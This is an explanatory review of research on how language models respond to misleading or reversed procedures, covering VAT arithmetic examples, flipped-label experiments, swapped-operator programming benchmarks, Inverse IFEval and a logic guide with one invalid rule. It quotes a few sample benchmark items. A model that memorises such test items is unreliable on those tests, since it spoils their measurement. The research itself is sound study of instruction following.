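# How language models follow misleading procedures

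## What it means to follow a misleading procedure

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to text. People often give them a procedure to follow for tasks such as pricing goods, repairing software or searching a catalogue. The procedure may be a single rule, a workflow in numbered steps, a diagnosis of what has gone wrong, or a longer document of instructions. A procedure is misleading if carrying it out as written leads to a wrong result.

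Most tests of language models reveal little about how they respond to misleading procedures. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* that the standard tests of code-writing models assume the instructions are correct. These tests score a model on doing what the user asks, so the scores don't show what it would do with a bad instruction.

### How a procedure reaches a model

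A model's input is one long text, and a procedure can enter it at several points. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, sorts messages by their source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs that the model calls, such as a search engine. Outside OpenAI's scheme, "system prompt" usually means the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A shop might keep its pricing rules there, hidden from customers. A rule can also appear in a user's question or in a document that a search returns.

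Procedures also come in skill files, which are reusable instructions for one type of task. Anthropic's *Skills overview* describes a version in which the model starts with only each skill's name and short description. The full instructions enter its input when a task matches the description.

AI developers do not intend all these channels to carry equal weight. Under OpenAI's scheme, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and text from a tool or a quotation has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. A user who writes "follow the steps on our wiki" grants that authority to all the steps, including any that are wrong.

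Two channels can also disagree. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) gives the example of a vegan cooking task that retrieves a classic tiramisu recipe. The recipe correctly lists eggs and mascarpone for tiramisu, but neither is vegan. Whether a procedure misleads therefore depends on the task as well as the text.

Procedures can go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a mistake by the author or a change in circumstances after they were written. Jaiswal and colleagues describe a developer who misdiagnoses a bug in good faith and passes the diagnosis on to the model. Changing tax rates can also make a correct procedure wrong. According to the *Finance (No. 2) Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*, the standard rate of value added tax (VAT), the British sales tax, rose from 17.5 to 20 per cent for supplies made on or after 4 January 2011. A shop's instruction to multiply prices by 1.175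 became out of date that day. On a £60 item it gives £70.50 instead of £72, an error small enough to go unnoticed for a while.

In experiments, researchers usually insert the error on purpose so that they know exactly what is wrong and what the right answer would have been. Jaiswal and colleagues used confident diagnoses that place the fault in the wrong part of a program. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one language model draft misleading workflows for others to follow, and a separate check confirmed that the workflows were plausible, relevant to the task and free of leaked answers. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) added one invalid rule to a sound guide to logical deduction, which permits inferring A from B when only "A implies B" holds.

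Deliberately introduced errors may not resemble the ones people make by accident. Wang and colleagues list guidance written by people, with more varied intentions and mistakes, as future work.

### Task rules and advisory procedures

Whether a model ought to follow a wrong rule depends on what the rule is for.

A task rule defines the correct answer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) give a model two numbers and a series of arithmetic steps, and ask for the value that the steps produce. The steps alone determine the correct answer, so if one of them called for addition where textbooks use multiplication, addition would be correct.

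An advisory procedure is a way to reach a goal that is defined independently of the procedure. The workflows that Wang and colleagues supply for mathematics problems are advisory, because a problem has the same answer whichever plan the solver adopts. Following the plan is right only as far as it helps, and Wang and colleagues state the ideal as following such guidance when it is useful and resisting it when it misleads.

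So a model should follow a false task rule but override a false advisory procedure, which is difficult because the two can look identical in writing.

A prompt might read, "To add 20% tax, divide by 1.2. The price is 60." Following the rule gives 60 ÷ 1.2 = 50, but the actual taxed price is 60 × 1.2 = 72. The British government's guide *Charging VAT* does the same multiplication for a £60 chair. It also divides by 1.2, but to remove tax from a price that already includes it, so a table costing £180 with tax costs £150 without. Someone could easily copy the division rule from the wrong paragraph and use it to add tax.

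The right answer depends on the user's purpose, even though the rule is false whatever the purpose. If the user is a teacher who wants to know what a pupil following that rule would write down, the right answer is 50, and a model that replies 72 has failed. But a furniture shop owner who is about to print a price label needs the answer 72. At £50, the shop would owe £8.33 in tax and keep £41.67 for a chair it meant to sell for £60 before tax.

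The prompt leaves that purpose partly open. The words "to add 20% tax" state a goal, and most readers would probably take the rule as advice. The arithmetic is also a warning sign, since adding a tax should never make a price fall. In everyday use, a model has to work from hints like these. In an experiment, the researcher decides which answer is correct, so the same response could be marked correct in one study and wrong in another. A finding about "obedience" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answer the researcher chose.

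### What a model can do with a bad rule

Stay with the shopkeeper, for whom the rule is advisory and 72 is right.

Literal execution means carrying out the procedure as written, including its wrong parts, so the model divides 60 by 1.2 and gets 50. Selective use means applying the parts that serve the goal and leaving out or correcting the rest. In this case, the model keeps the factor of 1.2 but multiplies instead of dividing, and gets 72. A model can also ignore the procedure and work from the question alone, adding a fifth of 60, which is 12, to 60 to get 72.

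The model can instead fall back on its prior, which is what it learned in training about how a symbol, word or task usually works. Tax sums are common in ordinary text, so a model may produce the usual result for this kind of sum, again 72, without using the rule.

Finally, the model can flag the error by telling the shopkeeper that the rule removes tax instead of adding it. It can do this with any of the figures or none, so it might give 50 with a warning, 72 with an explanation, or only a question. A marking scheme based only on the final number would not record whether the model flagged the error. OpenAI's specification generally favours asking when the user may have made a mistake and the next action could have serious consequences.

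A model reaches 72 whether it uses the procedure selectively, ignores it or falls back on its prior, so the correct answer does not show which it did. Panda and colleagues point out more generally that final-answer accuracy alone does not show whether a model carried out the procedure in its prompt. The difference matters because the three behaviours lead to different answers when the task changes slightly.

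Suppose the price is still 60, but the shopkeeper now says that the local tax is 25% and asks what the customer will pay in total. The shop's procedure reads: "To add the tax, divide by 1.25, then add 3 for delivery."

| Response | Original prompt | Prompt with 25% tax and delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Literal execution | 50 | 51 |
| Selective use | 72 | 78 |
| Ignoring the procedure | 72 | 75 |
| Falling back on a prior of 20% tax | 72 | 72 |

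Only selective use gives the right total, because the delivery charge appears only in the procedure. A test of selective use therefore works best when the procedure contains something the model needs and could not have guessed. The line between ignoring a procedure and falling back on the prior is blurry, because a model that ignores the shop's rule still relies on its training to know what a tax is. In the table, the two differ in whether the model used the 25% in the question.

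Wrong answers are ambiguous too. If the reply to the original prompt is 50, the obvious explanation is that the model followed the procedure literally, since there are few other ways to get 50. If the reply is 48, the model may have tried to follow the rule and made a mistake. The problem is worse when only two answers are possible. Hu and colleagues use logic problems with the answer "true" or "false", and they used a program to confirm that the reversed rule can lead to the wrong one, but a model can still give the wrong answer through an unrelated mistake.

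Even in a clear case of literal execution, the model may have failed to notice the error, or it may have been able to recognise the error and complied anyway. Jaiswal and colleagues test for this separately by showing the model the same program and the same wrong diagnosis, under a neutral label, and asking only whether the diagnosis identifies the real cause of the bug. Comparing the model's answer with its repair shows whether it can recognise a diagnosis as wrong and still follow it.

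### Comparing runs with and without the procedure

A single answer reveals little, so researchers compare runs. They give the same model the same task with no procedure, a sound one or a misleading one, and keep everything else the same, including the scoring, the rest of the prompt and the settings that control how the model picks its words. The result with no procedure is the unguided baseline. Jaiswal and colleagues, for example, present the same faulty program with a correct diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis and no diagnosis.

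The baseline is easy to leave out, but the other numbers are hard to interpret without it. Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 problems under a misleading procedure. If it solves 90 without the procedure, the procedure reduced its score by 30, but if it solves only 40 without it, the procedure helped despite being wrong.

The comparison still needs an unguided baseline when it includes a sound procedure. Suppose a model solves 80 problems with the sound procedure and 60 with the misleading one. If it solves 80 without guidance, the sound procedure made no difference to its score and the misleading one lowered it by 20. If it solves 60 without guidance, the sound procedure raised its score by 20 and the misleading one made no difference. The gap between the two guided scores is 20 in both cases, so Wang and colleagues subtract the unguided score separately from the score with a good workflow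 and the score with a bad one.

The sound condition guards against a different mistake, which is to conclude that a model can tell good procedures from bad when it ignores them all. Such a model does no worse with a misleading procedure, but it also does no better with a sound one. This check works only if the model fails some problems without a procedure, because otherwise it has no room to improve.

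For a task rule, the baseline instead shows the model's prior, which is the answer it gives out of habit. A model asked for the taxed price of a £60 chair, with no rule in the prompt, will probably reply 72. If the prompt gives the division rule as a task rule, the correct reply becomes 50. The model would hardly ever give 50 out of habit, so that reply is good evidence that the rule had an effect. A true rule that the model already knows can't provide this evidence, because the rule and the habit lead to the same figure.

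Total scores can mislead even with a baseline, because they reflect only the difference between gains and losses. The following invented results for 100 problems show how.

| Answer with no procedure | Answer with the misleading procedure | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 6 |

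The model solves 70 problems in each condition, so its accuracy is unchanged, but 30 of its answers differ, including 12 that went from right to wrong. Users with those 12 problems get worse answers even though the average is the same. A misleading procedure can also correct wrong answers, because most of its steps may be sound or because it may prompt the model to set out its working.

Hu and colleagues address this by pairing the answers to each problem with and without the procedure and recording two quantities. Reliance is the share of problems on which adding or removing the procedure changes the answer. Signed utility scores each problem +1 if the procedure turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. In the table, reliance is 30 per cent, but signed utility sums to zero because the +1s and −1s cancel.

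Measured reliance can be too high or too low. Model outputs are often partly random, so an answer may change between two runs of the same prompt, and the count will include that change. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by using the least random settings each service allows, but acknowledge that some variation can remain. Running the unguided condition twice would give a rough estimate of that variation.

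The opposite error, measuring no reliance on a procedure the model did follow, is harder to remove. As Hu and colleagues note, an unchanged answer cannot rule out that the model learned an equivalent procedure in training. A model that learned in training to multiply by 1.2 will answer 72 with or without the correct tax rule in its prompt. Its measured reliance on the rule for that problem is zero, even if it followed the rule exactly.

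## Reversed meanings that the model is told to adopt

When a reversed rule is part of the task, a model makes a mistake if it falls back on the meaning it learned in training. For example, if a prompt states that the plus sign means subtraction, then 8 + 2 is 6, and a model that answers 10 has failed. The reversed inference that Hu and colleagues added to a logic guide was different because that guide was advisory.

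### Flipped labels

Early experiments reversed meanings through examples, without stating any rule. Language models can pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new one for the model to label. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the examples, so that every favourable review was marked "negative". A model that follows the examples should label a new favourable review "negative" too.

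The answer key kept the true labels, so a model that adopts the reversal should score low. Suppose a model normally labels 80 per cent of reviews correctly. If it ignores the flipped examples, it still scores 80. If it reverses every answer, it matches the key only on the reviews it would normally get wrong, so it scores 20. Guessing gives 50, so a score well below 50 is hard to explain unless the model adopted the reversal.

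Wei and colleagues put 16 examples of each label in the prompt and averaged the results over several two-label tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 per cent with true labels in the examples and 22.5 per cent with every label flipped. Reversing every answer would have lowered its score to 9.7 per cent. If it was equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers, it followed the flipped examples about 84 per cent of the time. Small models' scores barely changed, and many stayed above 50 per cent with every label flipped. The GPT-3 models' scores dropped only to about 50 per cent, as if the examples had weakened the old meanings without establishing the new ones.

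Wei and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to override a prior as they get larger. The clearest evidence comes from Google's PaLM models, which had the same training data and differed only in size. The evidence from other models is weaker, partly because OpenAI had not published the sizes of several of them. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), also behaved like a small one. Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models for that reason, which makes the argument partly circular.

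Another experiment replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". These labels have no earlier meaning to override, so the model only has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of review. Large models lost little accuracy, but small ones lost a lot. So when a small model fails to follow flipped labels, it may be because the model is bad at learning any labels from examples, not because it has a strong prior.

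Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had a mixed effect. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, but Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. The tuning had improved learning from examples but also strengthened the ordinary meanings of the labels, and the second effect was stronger when the two conflicted. One likely reason is that the tuning data used words like "positive" in their normal sense throughout. Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect, though, since text-davinci-002 belonged to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

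Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to fix this. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters. A model can't guess that "foo" stands for "positive", so it has to work that out from the examples. The training included no flipped labels.

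To test symbol tuning, the researchers flipped the labels in the answer key as well as in the examples, so a high score here means that the model followed the flipped labels. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. The models had started far below chance, and these gains brought them only to about chance on average, though they did much better on some tasks. On tasks with ordinary labels and instructions, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9 to 57.6 per cent, while the larger models improved slightly.

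Two years later, Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on flipped labels. Krishna Kumar argues that words like "positive" act as anchors. Training fixes their meaning, and examples in the prompt can refine how a model applies that meaning but can't replace it. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero over thousands of predictions.

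Krishna Kumar's override score of zero provides no evidence about model behavior, because a prediction counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. The two labels always differ, so no model can score above zero.

The ordinary accuracy figures are more useful. With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 90.4 and 92.4 per cent of reviews correctly in two sets of film reviews. With eight flipped examples, its accuracy fell to 47.4 and 48.4 per cent, and it gave the flipped label about half the time, much as GPT-3 had.

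This does not show that small models "cannot flip their labels", as the subtitle claims. One flipped example lowered scores on these tasks by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered them by more than 40, so the effect was still growing when the experiment stopped. The prompts in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* had 32 examples for a two-label task. Krishna Kumar's prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of each review, even when the examples contradicted it, so a model that treated this instruction as the task rule would have been right to ignore the examples.

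### A language in which plus means minus

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that ambiguity by giving models a complete set of written rules for a small programming language. Its test, PLSemanticsBench, uses a cut-down version of C with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, conditionals and loops. The model sees the rules and a program, and has to give the final value of every variable.

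The rules are formal, so they leave nothing to common sense. Under the rule for the plus sign, for example, the expression v1 + v2 turns into the value v3 if v3 equals the sum of v1 and v2. To reverse the plus sign, the researcher changes this condition so that v3 equals v1 minus v2, and can leave the program unchanged.

Thimmaiah and colleagues altered the rules in two ways. KeywordSwap exchanges the meanings of familiar symbols: plus with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". KeywordObf keeps the ordinary operations but writes them with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which will rarely have appeared in a model's training data. A three-line program can serve as an example, with simple shapes in place of those letters.

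| Line | Ordinary rules | KeywordSwap | Same line in unfamiliar symbols | KeywordObf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 8` | a is 8 | a is 8 | `a ◆ 8` | a is 8 |
| `b = a + 2` | b is 10 | b is 6 | `b ◆ a ★ 2` | b is 10 |
| `c = b * 2` | c is 20 | c is 3 | `c ◆ b ● 2` | c is 20 |

Under KeywordSwap, the model looks up a and finds 8. The plus sign now means subtraction, so the model computes 8 − 2 = 6 and stores 6 in b. On the next line, the multiplication sign means division, so c is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Under KeywordObf, the model has to learn from the rules that the star means addition and the circle means multiplication, but it then does ordinary arithmetic.

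A model can also apply the reversed meaning on one line and the ordinary meaning on another. If it subtracts on the second line but multiplies on the third, it gets 12 for c. If it adds and then divides, it gets 5. Either lapse makes c wrong, and the main score gives credit only if every variable is right.

Reversed meanings can also occur in ordinary programming. Python and several other languages let programmers redefine the plus sign for their own data types, and Thimmaiah and colleagues give a short Python example in which it subtracts.

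They tested eleven models on 162 short programs adapted by hand from programming exercises, with the rules in two notations. Small-step semantics breaks each calculation into its smallest steps, with separate rules for evaluating the left side of a sum, evaluating the right side and adding the results. K semantics describes the same calculations with fewer, larger rules. The table gives the percentage of programs for which each model got the final state fully correct. The rules are in K notation in every column except the last. The first four models were prompted to reason step by step, and the other seven do so by design.

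| Model | No rules supplied | Ordinary rules | KeywordSwap | KeywordObf | KeywordSwap, small-step notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73 | 70 | 2 | 48 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 | 77 | 8 | 56 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 65 | 81 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 80 | 88 | 2 | 58 | 2 |
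| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 98 |

Many of the drops were larger than the "as much as 40 to 60 points" given in the paper's abstract. In K notation, seven of the eleven models lost between 68 and 86 points when the symbols were swapped, and in small-step notation DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 95 per cent to 3 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 3 points. QwQ 32B scored 71 per cent in one notation and 7 per cent in the other for the same reversal, so its ability to adopt a new meaning seems to depend heavily on how the rule is written.

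The most informative comparison in the experiment is between the swapped symbols and the unfamiliar ones, since both require the model to take meanings from the supplied rules. If the models were simply bad at applying written rules, they should have done about equally badly on both. In K notation, ten of the eleven models scored lower with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones, often by 40 points or more. This is good evidence that the models' priors interfered, because the main difference is that only the swapped symbols already have a meaning. In the experiments with labels, "foo" and "bar" served the same purpose as the unfamiliar symbols.

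The models failed even though they could read the notation. In a separate multiple-choice test, Thimmaiah and colleagues asked them to match each formal rule with a plain-English description, and most models scored close to 100 per cent under all three sets of rules. So a model could recognise that the plus sign now meant subtraction and still fail to subtract when it ran the program.

Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 26 to 78 per cent under ordinary rules in K notation, but under swapped rules the score fell from 6 to 2 per cent. The extra reasoning probably made the model better at running the program with the ordinary meanings instead of the swapped ones.

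Accuracy alone can't confirm that, because it doesn't distinguish a model that answered 20 in the example above from one that made a different mistake and answered 47. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small models told to depart from the standard answer, proposes a measure that does. Among the items that a model answers correctly under the standard instruction, it counts how often the model still gives the same answer under the changed one. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right at first and repeats 60 of those answers after the change, its failure rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent. Excluding items that the model couldn't do in the first place makes weak and strong models easier to compare.

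### Longer programs and smaller questions

Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores came from short programs, with a median of 19 lines. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested the three best models on programs translated from competition solutions, with a median of 106 lines, and on randomly generated programs, with a median of 794. With swapped symbols in K notation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent on the short programs, 85 per cent on the translated ones and 26 per cent on the generated ones. GPT-5-mini scored 79, 76 and 14 per cent respectively.

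Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 69 per cent of the longest programs right even with ordinary symbols, and its score fell to 49 per cent with unfamiliar symbols and 26 per cent with swapped ones. There was no such gap on short programs, so the old meanings seem to interfere again when the model has more to keep track of. The number of steps in a run can't be the whole reason, since the medians were similar, at 180 for the translated programs and 190 for the generated ones. The generated programs had far more text and deeper nesting.

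In a different task, models had to name the rules that apply in programs where no variable changes until the last step. Swapping the symbols lowered scores much less here, by at most 28 points in K notation and 9 in small-step notation. In the hardest task, models had to list every rule and every intermediate value in order. Only four models gave any correct answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 35 per cent. It scored no lower with swapped symbols than with ordinary ones, so the difficulty was mostly in producing a long record without a mistake.

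The newest of the eleven models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the scores may understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do, especially on long programs, where the models had the most room to improve.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, required much less of the model, which only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it would stop, name the rule responsible. The team took 491 working programs and made five broken copies of each. The errors were division by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, and putting a "break" or "continue" command outside a loop.

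On the short programs, swapped symbols lowered the models' scores by a median of 19 points and unfamiliar symbols by 32, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The choice of errors probably explains the difference. KeywordSwap changes the division sign but not the remainder sign or the words "break" and "continue", so only one of the five errors depends on a swapped symbol. KeywordObf replaces all of these symbols and words.

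A model that ignored the swap but made no other mistakes would still be right about the working program and four of its five broken copies, a score of 83 per cent. The three best models scored between 97 and 99 per cent with ordinary symbols and between 71 and 81 per cent with swapped ones, so they did no better than if they had never seen the new meanings. Marinov and colleagues also found that models had more trouble with division by zero under the swap, as one would expect if they read the division sign in the usual way.

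For two of those three models, the swap also hurt performance more than the unfamiliar symbols did. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, for example, dropped from 99 per cent to 77 with swapped symbols in K notation, but only to 98 with unfamiliar ones. The results for the exit-code study's strongest models therefore support the earlier finding about priors, while its overall medians mostly reflect how few questions the swap affected. The study tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones.

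### Redefined words and redefined arithmetic

A redefinition can also take effect immediately and then stop working. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one common word as if it were another. They built 870 ordered pairs from 30 words and measured how likely the model was to use each word next in an unfinished sentence.

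In their example, the model is told to read "letter" as "mouse" and given an unfinished sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over all the word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0 to 59 per cent and cut the probability of the ordinary one ("mouse") from 18 to 2 per cent. This is a much cleaner reversal than most of the models managed with the plus sign, though the model had to apply it only once.

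Goworek and Dubossarsky then added a sentence between the instruction and the test. "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more likely word again, although such a sentence had little effect without an instruction before it. "The letter eats crumbs", which fits the redefinition, changed almost nothing. When the instruction was reversed, so that "mouse" meant "letter", "The letter eats crumbs" switched the model's preference. The pattern held for four other wordings of the instruction, tested on 56 of the pairs.

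Some of this may not be disobedience. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid using "mouse" for a mouse, and a person might also take the extra sentence as a hint about which words to use. The instruction is about how to read a word, but the test measures which word the model writes. Formal rules for a plus sign don't have this ambiguity. The experiment does show that, at least in this one model, a single later sentence can override a redefinition that has taken effect. Earlier turns of a conversation can also conflict with an instruction.

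In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) took a well-known set of word problems and redefined the four basic arithmetic operators in each one. For instance, a prompt might define a + b as 2a + 3b, which makes 4 + 5 equal to 23. They did this to defeat memorisation, because the original problems are widely available online. A model that repeats a published answer from memory will now get the problem wrong.

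Four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters averaged 17 per cent after seeing two worked examples. All four scored zero after training only on final answers. The best method, which trained them to write each solution as a graph of calculations for a program to execute, reached 35 per cent. The scores are low, but Senatorov and colleagues give no matching results for the same problems with ordinary operators. With the two worked examples, the models also had to produce a valid graph, so some of their failures may be unrelated to the old meaning of the plus sign.

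### Instructions that oppose training habits

A model's priors can include habits of style and good conduct as well as the meanings of symbols. Models learn in training to give correct answers, comment their code and break up long replies with lists. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow instructions written to go against such habits. The name refers to IFEval, an earlier test that uses conventional instructions.

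The test has 1,012 items, half in Chinese and half in English, of eight types:

- questions that contain an error for the model to point out
- requests for text with deliberate mistakes, such as a set number of typing errors
- code without comments
- unconventional formatting, such as ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks
- deliberately wrong answers
- familiar-looking problems that tempt the model into a standard method of solution
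- instructions that change partway through
- questions to answer under assumptions contrary to fact

Another language model marks the replies. Zhang and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts and, after adjusting the prompts and the choice of marker for each type, reached 98 per cent agreement.

OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, had the highest overall score in English, 75.7 per cent, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had the lowest, 30.4 per cent. Scores varied widely between types, as a selection of the English results shows.

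| Model | Overall | Pointing out a flawed question | Unconventional formatting | Deliberately wrong answers | Counterfactual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 76 | 57 | 68 | 79 | 82 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 74 | 60 | 73 | 75 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 53 | 57 | 86 | 77 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67 | 30 | 47 | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54 | 6 | 58 | 58 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 52 | 45 | 31 | 64 |
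| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 40 | 35 | 22 | 22 | 52 |

Asking a model for deliberately wrong answers is the closest match to reversing a task rule. One item has ten easy questions, such as what a baby dog is called, and the model must get exactly five right. A model that answers all ten correctly fails. Claude 4 Opus followed the instructions in such items 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 31 per cent.

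Flawed questions call for nearly the opposite behaviour. In one of them, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total for 20 days from 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519. The correct total is 1520, so a good reply points out that none of the options is right, and a model that picks one gets no credit. A model's average score over all eight types therefore depends on following odd instructions in some types and resisting faulty questions in others.

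The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before it replies, scored 58 per cent on deliberately wrong answers, against 22 for the instruct version, but 6 per cent on flawed questions, against 35. The Chinese results in an earlier version of the paper, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), have the same pattern, with 95 against 20 on wrong answers and 17 against 45 on flawed questions. Longer reasoning may help a model carry out a strange instruction without making it more likely to object to a bad one.

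These models also all date from 2025. A more basic limitation is that Zhang and colleagues inferred the habits from their experience of how companies prepare training data, so a particular model may lack one of them. If a model already rarely comments its code, a high score for writing code without comments is no evidence that it can override a habit.

Two later tests check that an instruction really opposes a model's habit by first observing what the model does without the instruction. *Harness-IF* (2026) covers coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs over many steps. It places 302 rules in the files and settings that give such an agent its instructions, spread over 60 realistic tasks. Its main score counts only rules that oppose what the agent does unprompted. The researchers identify these by running the agent without the rules where possible, and otherwise by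 using their own judgement. *ReFormBench* (2026) applies the idea to formatting. It lets a model answer a question freely, then asks for a format that the answer did not have.

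## One reversed rule inside a sound reasoning procedure

Hu and colleagues gave twelve models a short guide to logical deduction, written as a skill file, with and without one reversed rule. The reversed rule is invalid, so a model that adopts it makes a mistake.

Their test, BackroomBench, has 300 logic problems and 283 mathematics problems. The name reflects their suspicion that the real influences on a model's answer lie behind its visible reasoning, as if in a back room.

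### A logic problem with a trap

The logic problems use made-up words, so a model can't answer them from general knowledge. Here is an invented example in the same style:

- Sam is a lorpus and a zumpus.
- Every lorpus is a dulpus.
- Every dulpus is loud.
- Every grimpus is a zumpus.
- No grimpus is loud.

The model has to decide whether "Sam is loud" is true or false. Sam is a lorpus, therefore a dulpus, and therefore loud, so the answer is "true". The fourth line can mislead the model. All grimpuses are zumpuses, but a zumpus need not be a grimpus, just as a mammal need not be a dog. A model that reverses this rule wrongly concludes that Sam is a grimpus and therefore not loud.

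The real problems are longer. Hu and colleagues generated 60 problems for each of five proof lengths (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps), and the correct answer to half of them is "true". Each problem has three side chains that reach the opposite conclusion from the proof, and reversing one particular rule leads into a wrong chain. A program checked the correct answer, the proof and the wrong answer that the reversed rule leads to.

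The "Forward Chaining" guide describes deduction in one direction only, from A to B when the rule is "if A then B". It sets out the method's purpose, when to use it, the steps, prohibited shortcuts and an output format. The misleading version keeps this structure and adds a line that permits inferring A from B.

Under the misleading version, the forward rules in the example still prove that Sam is loud, but the reversed rule proves that Sam is not. A model could follow the guide exactly and reach either answer, depending on which route it tried first.

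### Seven versions of the guide

Hu and colleagues ran every logic problem under seven conditions.

| Condition | Name on the guide | Procedure supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | No guide | None |
| Correct | Forward Chaining | One-way deduction |
| Paraphrase | Forward Chaining | One-way deduction in different words |
| Misleading | Forward Chaining | One-way deduction plus the line permitting reversal |
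| Name swap | Contradiction Checking | One-way deduction |
| Content swap | Forward Chaining | Take a proposed answer, try to prove its opposite, and revise it if that succeeds |
| Irrelevant | Problem Formalization | A complete procedure that does not apply to the task |

The mathematics problems come from an existing set of competition questions at five levels of difficulty. Six of the twelve models attempted them under the same seven conditions, except that a guide to breaking problems into parts replaced the guide to deduction.

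Hu and colleagues call their paired comparison of answers with and without a guide Backtrace. Let a be the answer with the guide, b the answer without it and c the correct answer. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. For one problem, reliance (r) and signed utility (u) are:

r = [a ≠ b]

u = [a = c] − [b = c]

A changed answer to a true-or-false question is either a helpful flip, from wrong to right, or a harmful one, from right to wrong. In mathematics a model can also exchange one wrong answer for another, which gives r = 1 and u = 0. If H of N true-or-false answers flip helpfully and K flip harmfully, average reliance is (H + K) ÷ N and the change in accuracy is (H − K) ÷ N, so the two averages are enough to estimate how many flips went each way. With the misleading guide, for example, Qwen2.5 32B changed 22 per cent of its answers and its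 accuracy did not move, which means about 33 helpful flips and 33 harmful ones.

### What the reversed rule did

The table shows the logic results. The first column of figures gives the unguided baseline in per cent, and the next two give changes from it in percentage points. The last three give the reliance rate, which is the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | No guide | Correct guide | Misleading guide | Reliance, correct | Reliance, misleading | Reliance, irrelevant |
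|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48 | −5 | −1 | 29 | 33 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57 | +17 | +15 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 47 | −1 | +1 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 68 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 71 | +3 | +2 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 58 | 0 | −1 | 38 | 34 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94 | +2 | +3 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
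| GPT-5-nano | 86 | −1 | −1 | 19 | 22 | 19 |
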